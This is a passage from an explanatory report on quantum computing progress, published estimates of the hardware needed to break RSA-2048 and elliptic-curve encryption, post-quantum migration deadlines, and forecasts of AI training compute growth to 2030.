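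The program calculated the ideal probability of each string that IBM published. From these probabilities, Manabe and colleagues estimated a fidelity of 0.35, which agrees with IBM's lower bound. The quantum computer therefore appears to have worked as IBM said, but classical computers could also do the task. The calculation used about 159 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $300 to $600 at the rental prices quoted in the previous section. Producing equally noisy samples, rather than checking IBM's, would have taken an estimated 10.6 minutes on the same chips, less time than the quantum computer needed.

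Joining the qubits into a ring removes the unconnected ends. Manabe and colleagues estimate that calculating a single output probability for the revised circuit would take about 8.5 × 10²⁵ multiplications of complex numbers. That is about as much arithmetic as training one of the largest AI models, and by a rough calculation it would take 1,024 H100 GPUs over a thousand years.

This conclusion covers only exact methods of the kind they studied. Martiel and colleagues tried many other leading methods and also found them impractical, though they expect simulations to improve. The revised IBM paper now lists the three critics as co-authors, so it still lacks a fully independent challenge.

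### Detecting errors without correcting them

The code in the IBM experiment only detects errors, although some accounts describe the experiment as a run on 70 logical qubits. When a check finds an error, the researchers discard the whole run. In the revised experiment, they kept about one run in 2,600. The checks raised the fidelity 131-fold but cut the rate of usable samples 990-fold, compared with the same circuit without them.

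Troyer and colleagues point out that discarding runs becomes impractical as calculations grow, because the chance of an error-free run falls exponentially. If a circuit twice as large had to pass twice as many independent checks, only about one run in seven million would survive. Collecting the same number of samples would then take about 26 days instead of 14.5 minutes, even if each run took no longer. For a circuit four times as large, it would take roughly half a million years.

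Full error correction lets a quantum computer repair errors and keep running. Experiments on Willow and Helios showed that this works for stored data, but they used only one or a few logical qubits. IBM's circuit was large and hard to simulate, but it ran without full error correction. None of these experiments combined full error correction with a task that an ordinary computer can't do.

### Whether qubits follow a Moore's law

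Olivier Ezratty, a quantum technology writer, argued in *Is there a Moore's law for quantum computing?* (2023) that Moore's law does not easily carry over to qubits, and that qubit quality was improving slowly, particularly in large machines. Sycamore used 53 qubits in 2019. Willow has 105 and Helios has 98, but the two differ greatly in reliability.

The number of logical qubits can also mislead. In the Helios tests, roughly the same number of ions served as six logical qubits with 550 errors per million rounds, two with 38, or one with 5. Troyer and colleagues warn that a single headline number means little without the trade-offs behind it, so they recommend tracking reliability, the number of logical qubits, the range of operations they support, and speed together.

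The logical error rate at distance 7 shows how hard it is to find a trend. The best figure fell from 1,430 per million in August 2024 to 772 in November 2025, about a 1.6× improvement a year. Helios then reached 5 in October 2026. At the earlier rate, that improvement would have taken about ten years, so Helios was roughly nine years ahead of trend. This is close to the ten-year minimum that AI Impacts set for a jump, but the earlier trend consists of only two results from one company and leaves out ion machines, which had been developing separately, much as aeroplanes had before they could cross the Atlantic.

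Modest improvements in hardware can also produce large drops in logical error rates. At distance 7, the logical error rate scales with the fourth power of the physical error rate, so a 154-fold improvement in the logical rate requires physical error rates to fall only about 3.5-fold relative to the threshold. A much steadier improvement in physical error rates could therefore look like a jump in logical ones.

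Increasing the number of qubits is likely to take longer. At Helios's suppression factor, 1,000 logical qubits with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would take about 940,000 physical qubits, roughly 10,000 times as many as Helios has. Similarly, Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, quoted by Live Science, said a scaled-up version could be useful with fewer than a million qubits. If the number of qubits doubled every two years, reaching 940,000 would take about 26 years. A faster pace is possible, but these experiments provide no evidence of one.

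### How AI has helped

AI has improved quantum computers mainly by decoding errors and tuning hardware. In the 2024 Willow experiment, a neural network decoder produced 16% fewer logical errors than the best conventional decoder the team used.

Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind later used reinforcement learning to adjust more than a thousand control settings on a Willow chip. The program makes small random changes to the settings, counts how often the chip's error checks detect an error, and moves toward settings that produce fewer detections. This reduced logical errors by about another 20% after experts had tuned the chip as well as they could. When the researchers deliberately made some settings drift, the program kept the error rate 2.4 times as stable as with fixed settings.

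This method could become more important for long calculations, because engineers now have to stop the machine to recalibrate it. In simulations, the method tuned a distance-15 code with tens of thousands of settings and needed no more learning steps than for smaller codes. But the experiment restarted a short program many times, and nobody has yet used the method to keep one long calculation running.

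On a logarithmic scale, the 20% reduction accounts for about a third of Willow's improvement from 1,430 to 772 errors per million. The rest came from other advances, including a newer neural network decoder called AlphaQubit2.

On Helios, AI decoders did not improve accuracy. At distance 5, the two neural networks failed in 37 and 29 runs, while a conventional decoder failed in 17. Both networks were fast enough for real-time use, but so was another conventional decoder. Helios's large advantage over Willow came from its hardware and its error-correcting code.

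AI can also help design quantum programs. Xu and colleagues used agents based on models from Anthropic and OpenAI to find faster ways to simulate four kinds of quantum system. Within a week, the agents cut the runtime projected from rigorous error bounds by factors of 21 to 185. The runtime fell only about fourfold when estimated from numerical tests. Every technique behind these gains was already in the literature, and the agents never ran their designs on a quantum computer.

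## Engineering estimates for breaking encryption, and the deadlines built on them

RSA, a widely used encryption system, is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large public number into its two secret prime factors. In RSA-2048, that number is 2,048 bits long. Factoring it on ordinary computers would take about 240 billion times as much work as the current record, and closing that gap at the pace of Moore's law would take about 76 years. A large enough quantum computer could factor the number in days with Shor's algorithm, which works by finding a hidden repeating pattern.

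No existing quantum computer can break the RSA encryption in use today, so researchers estimate how large one would have to be. Their estimates have fallen from 20 million physical qubits in 2019 to about 100,000 or fewer in 2026. Governments have set deadlines for replacing RSA, and in 2026 the United States moved its own to an earlier date.

### How researchers estimate the size of the machine

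Gidney (2025) gives a full worked estimate in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*. His version of Shor's algorithm needs about 1,400 logical qubits, most of them idle at any moment, and performs about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates over the whole attack. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and quantum circuits use it to add numbers. These gates account for most of the computing resources the attack needs, because the machine has to prepare magic states for every one.

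One run takes about 12 hours, and the machine checks for errors a million times a second. With up to 1,600 logical qubits, the number of chances for a logical error is

1,600 × 12 × 3,600 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.9 × 10¹³.

If each chance has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, about 93% of runs finish without a logical error.

Gidney assumes that one physical gate in 1,000 fails. At that rate, a distance-25 surface code reaches the target with 1,352 physical qubits per active logical qubit. Idle logical qubits need only 430 each because an extra layer of checks covers many of them together.

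| Part of the machine | Logical qubits | Physical qubits each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Active storage | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Work area, including magic state production | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Whole machine | 1,537 | – | 897,864 |

Gidney rounds the total up to a million physical qubits. His formula for active storage gives 152 logical qubits rather than 131, but the rounding covers the extra 28,000 or so physical qubits.

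The runtime depends mainly on how fast the machine can make magic states. It produces enough for one Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds, so a typical addition or table look-up takes up to 2 milliseconds and a full run takes 12.07 hours. The method needs about 9.2 successful runs, because each run uses a shortened input and reveals only part of the answer. Allowing for the 7% of runs that fail, the attack takes

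12.07 × 9.2 ÷ 24 ÷ 0.933 ≈ 5 days.

Longer keys would not help much against a quantum computer. Going from a 2,048-bit number to a 4,096-bit one raises Gidney's estimate from 1,399 logical qubits to 2,692, and from 6.5 billion Toffoli gates to 40 billion. The same change would multiply the work for the best classical method by roughly 800 billion.

### Which encryption each estimate concerns

Some of the lowest published figures are for elliptic-curve encryption with 256-bit keys (ECC-256), which is about as hard as RSA for ordinary computers to break but easier for quantum ones. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that breaking it would take 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. That is about a seventieth of the gates needed for RSA-2048.

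The best-known RSA estimate before Gidney's came from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019). Three papers published in 2026 give much lower qubit counts: *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues), *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues), and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues).

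The last column below is qubits multiplied by days, to show how much of a lower qubit count comes from running the machine longer. A cycle is one round of error checks.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Runtime | Assumed hardware | Million qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid, 1 µs cycle | 6.7 |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | 900,000 | 5 days | Same | 4.5 |
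| Webster and colleagues | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | 1 month | Longer links between qubits, 1 µs cycle | 3 |
| Webster and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 9.5 million | 1 month | Longer links, 1 ms cycle | 290 |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms, 1 ms cycle | 10 |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 13,255 | about 27 years | Same | 130 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3 days | Cat qubits, 1 µs cycle | 0.07 |
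| Babbush and colleagues | ECC-256 | under 500,000 | minutes | Superconducting grid, 1 µs cycle | under 0.01 |
| Cain and colleagues | ECC-256 | 26,000 | 10 days | Movable atoms, 1 ms cycle | 0.3 |
| Cain and colleagues | ECC-256 | 9,739 | about 2.5 years | Same | 9 |

The figures of 27 years and 2.5 years follow from the formulas of Cain and colleagues. Their 13,255-qubit design takes about 0.13 seconds per Toffoli gate, so 6.5 billion gates take 27 years. The "10,000 qubits" in their title therefore refers to an attack on ECC-256 that would take 2.5 years. Their smallest design for RSA-2048, with 11,033 qubits, would need about a century. In their abstract, they write that 26,000 qubits could break ECC-256 in "just a few days", but their detailed figure is 10 days.

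### What researchers traded for fewer qubits

Gidney's 2025 estimate uses the same hardware assumptions as the 2019 estimate, so the 22-fold drop came entirely from better algorithms and error-correcting codes.

One large saving in qubits came from a 2024 method by Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher. Earlier versions of Shor's algorithm held numbers as long as the key, while the new method works with remainders. For example, the product of 8 and 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7 and 6 when divided by 11, and 72 is the only number below 77 with both remainders. The quantum computer can handle one small prime at a time, reuse the same qubits for the next, and keep only a 33-bit approximation of the final result.

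*Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which describes a computer-checked version of the attack, lists a standard circuit for RSA-2048 at 6,190 logical qubits and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates. These numbers match Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 formulas. The remainder method cut the logical qubits to about 1,400, but its first version needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney reduced the gate count to 6.5 billion, which is still 2.4 times the 2019 count.

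He also packed idle qubits more densely and gave less space to making magic states. The result is a much smaller machine that runs 15 times as long. The total number of qubit-days fell by only about a third, so most of the reduction in qubits came from accepting a longer run. The reduction still matters because the size of the machine is the main obstacle, and an attacker may be willing to wait a week.

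In 2025 Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his hardware assumptions. Nine months later, Webster and colleagues made that cut by allowing links between qubits that are not neighbors. The surface code needs links only between neighbors, but it stores just one logical qubit in each block. The longer links let Webster and colleagues use quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes, which store many logical qubits in one block. The largest such code that Cain and colleagues use stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones, not counting those that perform the checks.

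Atoms suit these codes because lasers can move them next to one another, but a round of error checks takes about a thousand times as long on atoms as on a superconducting chip. Webster and colleagues found that a machine this slow would need 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) instead describes dividing the calculation among linked processors. A single processor would take 164.5 days per run.

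The 22,593-qubit estimate depends much more on new hardware. It assumes a machine built from cat qubits, which store data in the microwave field of a superconducting circuit in a way that makes flips between 0 and 1 extremely rare. The machine mainly has to correct one other kind of error, which takes far fewer qubits. But Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the cat-qubit company Alice & Bob, assume that a qubit goes about 100 years between flips, which they acknowledge is far beyond anything measured. If each qubit flipped once an hour, they estimate that the attack would need about 45,000 qubits.

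### How far the estimates depend on error rates

A physical error rate of one in 1,000 is a standard assumption. But at the error rates Google measured on Willow in 2024, a logical qubit as reliable as Gidney's would need about 13,000 physical qubits instead of 1,352.

*Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) recalculates the requirement using error rates measured on superconducting machines. The median for RSA-2048 is about 4.6 times the usual figure, and the 90% interval spans a factor of about forty. The interval is wide because these machines operate near the error threshold, where a slightly higher physical error rate requires a much larger code. Different estimation methods also disagree by about a factor of two.

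Nobody can check any of these figures against a real attack. In November 2026, *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* still put the requirement at hundreds of thousands to millions of physical qubits, and described scaling up the more compact codes as a remaining challenge. The estimates are therefore good evidence that breaking encryption has become easier in theory, but weak evidence of when anyone will do it.

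### Post-quantum cryptography and stored data

Post-quantum cryptography is encryption designed to resist both quantum and classical attacks. It runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems for which nobody knows a fast quantum algorithm. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted its first three post-quantum standards.

Two uses of encryption need replacing. Key establishment lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public channel, and digital signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Key establishment is more urgent because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists, which is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". An attacker can't forge signatures until the quantum computer exists.

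The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for when to start replacing encryption. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break it. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z.

Suppose an agency in 2026 sends records that must stay secret for 10 years (x) and needs four years to change its systems (y), and a quantum computer that can break its encryption arrives in 2035, nine years away (z). Then x + y is 14, five more than z. The last records sent under the old encryption, in 2030, must stay secret until 2040, but an attacker who stored them could read them in 2035. To avoid this, the agency would have had to finish changing its systems by 2025.

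By the same reasoning, if an agency meets a 2030 deadline, its five-year secrets are safe as long as the machine arrives no earlier than 2035, but its 25-year secrets are safe only if it arrives no earlier than 2055.

In cryptocurrencies, a thief who forges a single signature can take money permanently. Babbush and colleagues distinguish fast quantum computers, such as superconducting ones, from slow ones, such as those built from atoms. A fast machine might break a key in the roughly ten minutes before the Bitcoin network records a payment, while a slow one could attack only keys that had been public for longer. The researchers estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are both dormant and vulnerable. Owners who have lost their private keys cannot move their coins to safer addresses, so no deadline for switching will protect those coins.

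### Official deadlines

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. The text, reprinted in Embedded Computing Design's *President Trump Announces Executive Order 14412* (2026), cites the risk that adversaries are already collecting data to decrypt later. According to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*, the order brought the previous US deadlines forward by about four to five years.

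| Who | What must change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Key establishment in their most important systems | 31 December 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Digital signatures in the same systems | 31 December 2031 |
| US government suppliers, under a planned rule | Compliance with NIST standards, including post-quantum ones | End of 2030 |
| EU critical infrastructure | Transition to post-quantum encryption | End of 2030 |
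| UK organizations | Highest-priority systems, then all systems | 2031, then 2035 |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* gives the dates for US agencies, and Techzine gives those for suppliers and the EU. The UK dates come from 2025 guidance by the National Cyber Security Centre, which also asks organizations to identify by 2028 what they need to replace.

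According to Mondaq's *The Next Frontier Of Quantum Innovation*, the US order excludes national security systems and sets no deadlines for private operators of critical infrastructure unless they are government contractors. The order also doesn't define "covered contractors".

Three days after the order, the White House budget office told agencies to migrate in phases and submit their plans (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). In October, NIST published a roadmap to help organizations plan how to adopt its standards (Dille, 2026, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*). The order also requires a pilot migration by the end of 2027, which leaves agencies three years to apply what they learn before the first main deadline.

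### When such a machine might exist

The clearest measured trend is for computers built from neutral atoms. Menssen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation*, found that the largest number of qubits has grown about 1.8× a year, doubling every 14 months, while gate errors have fallen about 40% a year. Researchers have computed with up to about 500 atoms. Cain and colleagues estimate that breaking RSA-2048 in 97 days would take 102,000 atoms, which growth of 1.8× a year would reach in about nine years, around 2035.

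Superconducting machines have further to go. If their qubit counts also grew 1.8× a year from Willow's 105 in 2024, they would reach Webster and colleagues' estimate of 100,000 around 2036 and Gidney's estimate of 900,000 around 2040. Better error-correcting codes would bring these dates forward, and higher error rates would push them back.

Menssen and colleagues call their growth rates a coarse estimate. The largest arrays and the most accurate gates have usually come from different experiments. Researchers have trapped more than 6,000 atoms at once, for example, but have not yet computed with that many. Menssen and colleagues think neutral-atom computers could become practical within a decade if the number of qubits can keep growing to between 100,000 and a million.

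Techzine reports that Microsoft expects to be able to build a scalable quantum computer by 2029, but a company's target for its own product is weak evidence of when it will arrive. Specialists surveyed in 2024 by the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organization, gave on average a roughly one-fifth to one-third chance that a machine able to break RSA-2048 would exist within ten years. They answered before Gidney and others published lower estimates of the hardware needed, in 2025 and 2026.

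### The case for acting before the date is known

A government can justify a 2030 deadline without expecting a quantum computer large enough to break encryption by then. If there is a one-in-four chance of such a machine by the mid-2030s, any encrypted data recorded today that must stay secret for ten years is already at risk. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supports phasing out vulnerable systems after 2030 and banning them after 2035 because he doesn't want security to depend on slow progress.

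The main argument for waiting is that the new methods have been studied for less time. In 2022 two researchers at KU Leuven broke SIKE, a candidate for a later NIST standard, in 62 minutes on an ordinary computer. An organization that had relied on SIKE alone would have exchanged a future risk for an immediate one. Hybrid encryption, which Pappalardo and colleagues recommend during the transition, largely removes this objection because an attacker has to break both the old method and the new one. Organizations can also design their software so they can replace an encryption method without rewriting every program that uses it.

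Waiting for a clear warning is riskier when researchers keep the details of new attacks secret. Babbush and colleagues withheld the details of their improved attack and published a cryptographic proof that it works as claimed. They argue that other researchers should also stop publishing such details, which would make further progress harder for outsiders to judge.

Successful attacks on shorter keys might not give much warning either. Gidney estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit RSA number needs 742 logical qubits, a little over half as many as a 2,048-bit one. If the number of logical qubits doubled every 14 months, a machine large enough to break RSA-2048 would follow only about a year after one that could break the shorter key. The US government has given its agencies four and a half years to replace key establishment in just their most important systems.

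## Forecasts of compute growth to 2030 and beyond

Forecasters of AI compute start from existing chips and a long record of training runs, whereas encryption deadlines depend on a quantum computer that nobody has built. Some of the AI compute forecasts are now old enough to check. Forecasters have been good at showing that a trend could not last, but much worse at predicting the growth rate that followed.

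### Extrapolation, bottlenecks, economic models and surveys

The simplest forecasting method extends a measured trend. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, so growth of 4× to 5× a year would bring the largest training run to roughly 1 to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2030. An extrapolation cannot show when money, electricity or chips will run out.

A bottleneck analysis estimates how much of each input will exist in a given year and calculates the largest training run that each would allow. The smallest of these runs is the upper limit, and companies may choose to stay well below it.

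Economic models use equations to connect investment, research and results. They can describe situations with no precedent, but their outputs depend heavily on their assumptions. One model, GATE, implies that the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI today, about 25 times what the world now spends on it in a year. Epoch AI calls that prediction dubious.

Expert surveys collect specialists' judgments, which can reflect factors that equations leave out. The questions are usually about when AI will reach some level of ability, so the answers provide little direct information about compute.

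### CSET's 2022 forecast of a slowdown

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time to see when that growth would become impossible to sustain. On that trend, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have needed about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost over $450 million at Google's cloud prices. By May 2023, one model would have cost about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson. By June 2026, it would have cost more than the US economy produces in a year.

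Cheaper chips would hardly have prolonged the growth. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the latest end date would move only to May 2027. When a quantity doubles every 3.4 months, a limit K times higher postpones the end by 3.4 × log₂ K months, so even a tenfold error in the limit shifts the end date by less than a year.

The same arithmetic limited the effect of an error in their second argument, about the supply of chips. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year, and that by the end of 2025 a single model would need all of them for three years. Their chip count was far too high. Nvidia, which they credited with 80% of the market, reportedly shipped only 2.64 million data center chips in 2022, according to Epoch AI. Correcting the count would bring the limit forward by about a year.

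Their third argument was that coordinating thousands of chips causes data congestion, which some experts thought might prevent models like GPT-3 from using many more processors.

Lohn and Musser expected the 3.4-month doubling trend to break within two to three years at the latest, and suspected that it already had. They were right that it would not last, since by July 2025 it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly a thousand times what Grok 4 used. They also came close on GPT-4, which did not yet exist. They assumed it would have a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 and calculated that it would need at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice Epoch AI's later estimate.

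Their broader conclusion has held up less well. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialized applications than on more compute, and advised governments to prioritize talent over outspending rivals on computing power. A later one-page paper, CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing, but training compute kept growing 4× to 5× a year.

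Lohn and Musser underestimated how much private companies would pay for computing power. They described $2 billion for one model as a very high price, though within a nation's budget. By 2025, the hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus had cost nearly $10 billion. The machine ran 200,000 chips together, so the difficulty of coordinating chips had not stopped growth either.

### Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of power, chips, data and latency

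In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars for the chips and their data centers. Reaching that size from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take six years of continued growth of 4× a year.

The power calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Its 16,000 H100 chips, at 1,700 watts each with cooling and other equipment, needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

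5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 200, and 200 × 27 MW ≈ 6 gigawatts (GW).

To estimate the supply of power, Epoch AI projected that US data center capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW and that non-AI work would use 60 GW. It then assumed that one company might have a third of the remaining 30 GW and use 80% of its share for a single training run, or about 8 GW spread over several sites.

For data, the limit follows from the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each piece of text. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion pieces of distinct text, and a model trains most efficiently with about 20 pieces per parameter, which implies 25 trillion parameters. The largest such run would therefore take

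6 × (2.5 × 10¹³) × (5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Images and video might triple the supply of training data. Because the best model size grows along with the data, that would allow a training run to use about ten times as much compute.

The most distant limit is latency, the unavoidable delay in each step. Training has to finish one batch of data before starting the next, and larger models have more layers that must run in order. Splitting the work among more chips cannot remove this delay. Larger batches can offset it only up to a point, after which they add little to what the model learns.

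| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips available for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Text, images, video and audio | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion pieces | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. Two years later, both are growing at least as fast as it assumed. It projected that production of AI chips would rise by 30 to 100% a year and that chips would get 44% faster each year, so computing power would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. The measured rate since 2024 is 2.5×. Epoch AI also calculated that the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents for one company to train at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If sales keep growing at their present rate,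 the total sold will pass that number in 2027.

AI's electricity use has grown even faster than the central estimate. In July 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, and it estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the US. American AI data centers may therefore already draw about half of the 30 GW projected for 2030. If the record for power at a single site kept growing 2.3× a year, it would reach 6 GW around the end of 2028.

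Data limits have probably loosened as well. Epoch AI excluded AI-generated text from its estimate because the evidence on it was mixed. Since then, developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts at problems.

The 2024 analysis was right about what the industry could build, but it may have overestimated how much of that computing power a developer would devote to one model. Its assumption that 80% would go to one training run now looks much too high, because OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments. If a company used only 10%, the same chips would support a run one-eighth as large, or about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁹.

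Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would take a 400-fold increase over Grok 4's training compute, or growth of only 3× a year from Grok 4's release. But if Grok 4 still holds the record at the end of 2026, growth will have to average about 4.5× a year over the remaining four years.

Later forecasts from the same institute are also fairly optimistic about supply. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can probably continue until 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for a change are shifts in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an extrapolation that the leading machine of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. Epoch AI thought companies could probably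 find the chips and the money, but perhaps not the power.

Financing is a more recent worry, because the largest AI companies now plan projects that cost far more than their profits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic's plans and found that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the first thing to stop growth.

### Lead times that lengthen with scale

A company can have enough money and electricity and still grow more slowly because large projects take longer. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI argues that investors will not risk a thousandfold expansion at once. They will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase and wait for the products to earn money before deciding on the next, and each stage will take longer than the last.

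| Compute investment | What the company has to arrange | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Major upgrades to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

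Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay, although its discussion of the uncertainty starts from eight months. At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the growing delays would push the date to about 2035.

The main objection is that determined companies can build faster. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, whereas a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Companies could also seek permits before they have the money. If a developer gave a larger share of its compute to training, its training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another year or two after growth in its total compute slowed.

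Spending has not slowed so far. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows Anthropic's spending growing even faster. Some of the money pays for higher prices, since AI chip rental prices had risen by about 30% by May. The lead-time argument is still plausible, but the strongest effects are expected at $300 billion and above, which no single developer has reached.

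### The nine-month limit on training runs

Training runs for frontier language models have become about 1.4× longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months would be wasteful, because a developer that started later could use better chips and methods.

A simple version of the argument gives almost exactly that length. Suppose a company wants a model by a fixed date and starts training L years earlier, with the technology of that day. If hardware and algorithms together improve by a factor of G a year, the value of the run is proportional to

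L × G^(−L),

which is highest when L = 1 ÷ ln G. Epoch AI uses improvements of 3× a year for algorithms and 1.35× for hardware, so G is 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Faster progress would shorten it. If algorithms improved 10× a year, the best length would be only 4.6 months, so an acceleration in AI research could slow the growth of individual training runs.

On current trends, frontier runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stops growing and nothing replaces it, growth in training compute falls from 5× a year to

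5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.6×.

The doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 to 6.5 months. After four years, the largest run would be about 160 times its starting size instead of 625 times.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, independently calculates nearly the same rate. It compares the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with one due in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, which would be 160 times as fast. Speed therefore grows 3.55× a year, and training runs get 1.4× longer each year, so training compute grows about 5× a year.

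Longer runs account for about a fifth of the present trend on a logarithmic scale (ln 1.4 ÷ ln 5 = 0.21). In Epoch AI's older breakdown, for the period since 2018, their share was about a third. Removing a third of today's trend would reduce growth to 2.9× a year, but the more recent estimate of a fifth is a better guide for a forecast from 2027. Developers could also make up for the lost growth by using more chips per run.

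### When the largest labs run out of spare compute

AI developers' computing power can grow faster than the world total only while they can take a larger share from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had about 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had grown about 4× a year, while the world total tripled in 2025.

If the two companies start with 20% of total supply, and their compute keeps growing 4× a year while total supply grows 3×, their share rises by a third each year. It passes 40% after about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If four or five leading developers all grow this fast, the spare capacity runs out sooner. Once it runs out, the combined compute of frontier developers cannot grow faster than total supply.

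Supply would have to grow faster for them to keep growing 4× a year. Even with better chips, capital spending would need to more than double every year. Doubling annually from $1 trillion in 2027 would take it to $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

This is the strongest of the three arguments for a slowdown, because it relies on simple arithmetic and holds even if companies build very quickly. But it gives only a rough date, because Epoch AI had too little data to establish stable trends for individual companies.

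Compute would still grow during a slowdown, because even with constant spending, companies would add chips every year and the chips would improve. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, predicts that growth in pre-training compute will fall close to the rate of improvement in hardware price-performance once each company has about 10 GW. Epoch AI estimates that rate at 1.35× a year in its run-length analysis and 1.49× in its chip sales data. The Moore's law rate, 1.41×, falls between the two. Training compute would then grow at roughly its old rate, but from a level millions of times higher than the old trend would have reached.

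Some forecasts for the 2030s are considerably higher. The think tank CNAS (2024) projected that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra FLOP, could reach about a million times the amount used for GPT-4. It judged that private companies could pay for this without fundamental breakthroughs in chips.

### How a compute slowdown would affect AI capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

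Y = F(A × C) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A measures how much better algorithms multiply its effect, and E is the compute used for experiments. The second equation has the same form as Tadepalli's model of AI research, with experiment compute in place of research output. After a short adjustment, A grows in proportion to E. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total research compute, then

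growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute,

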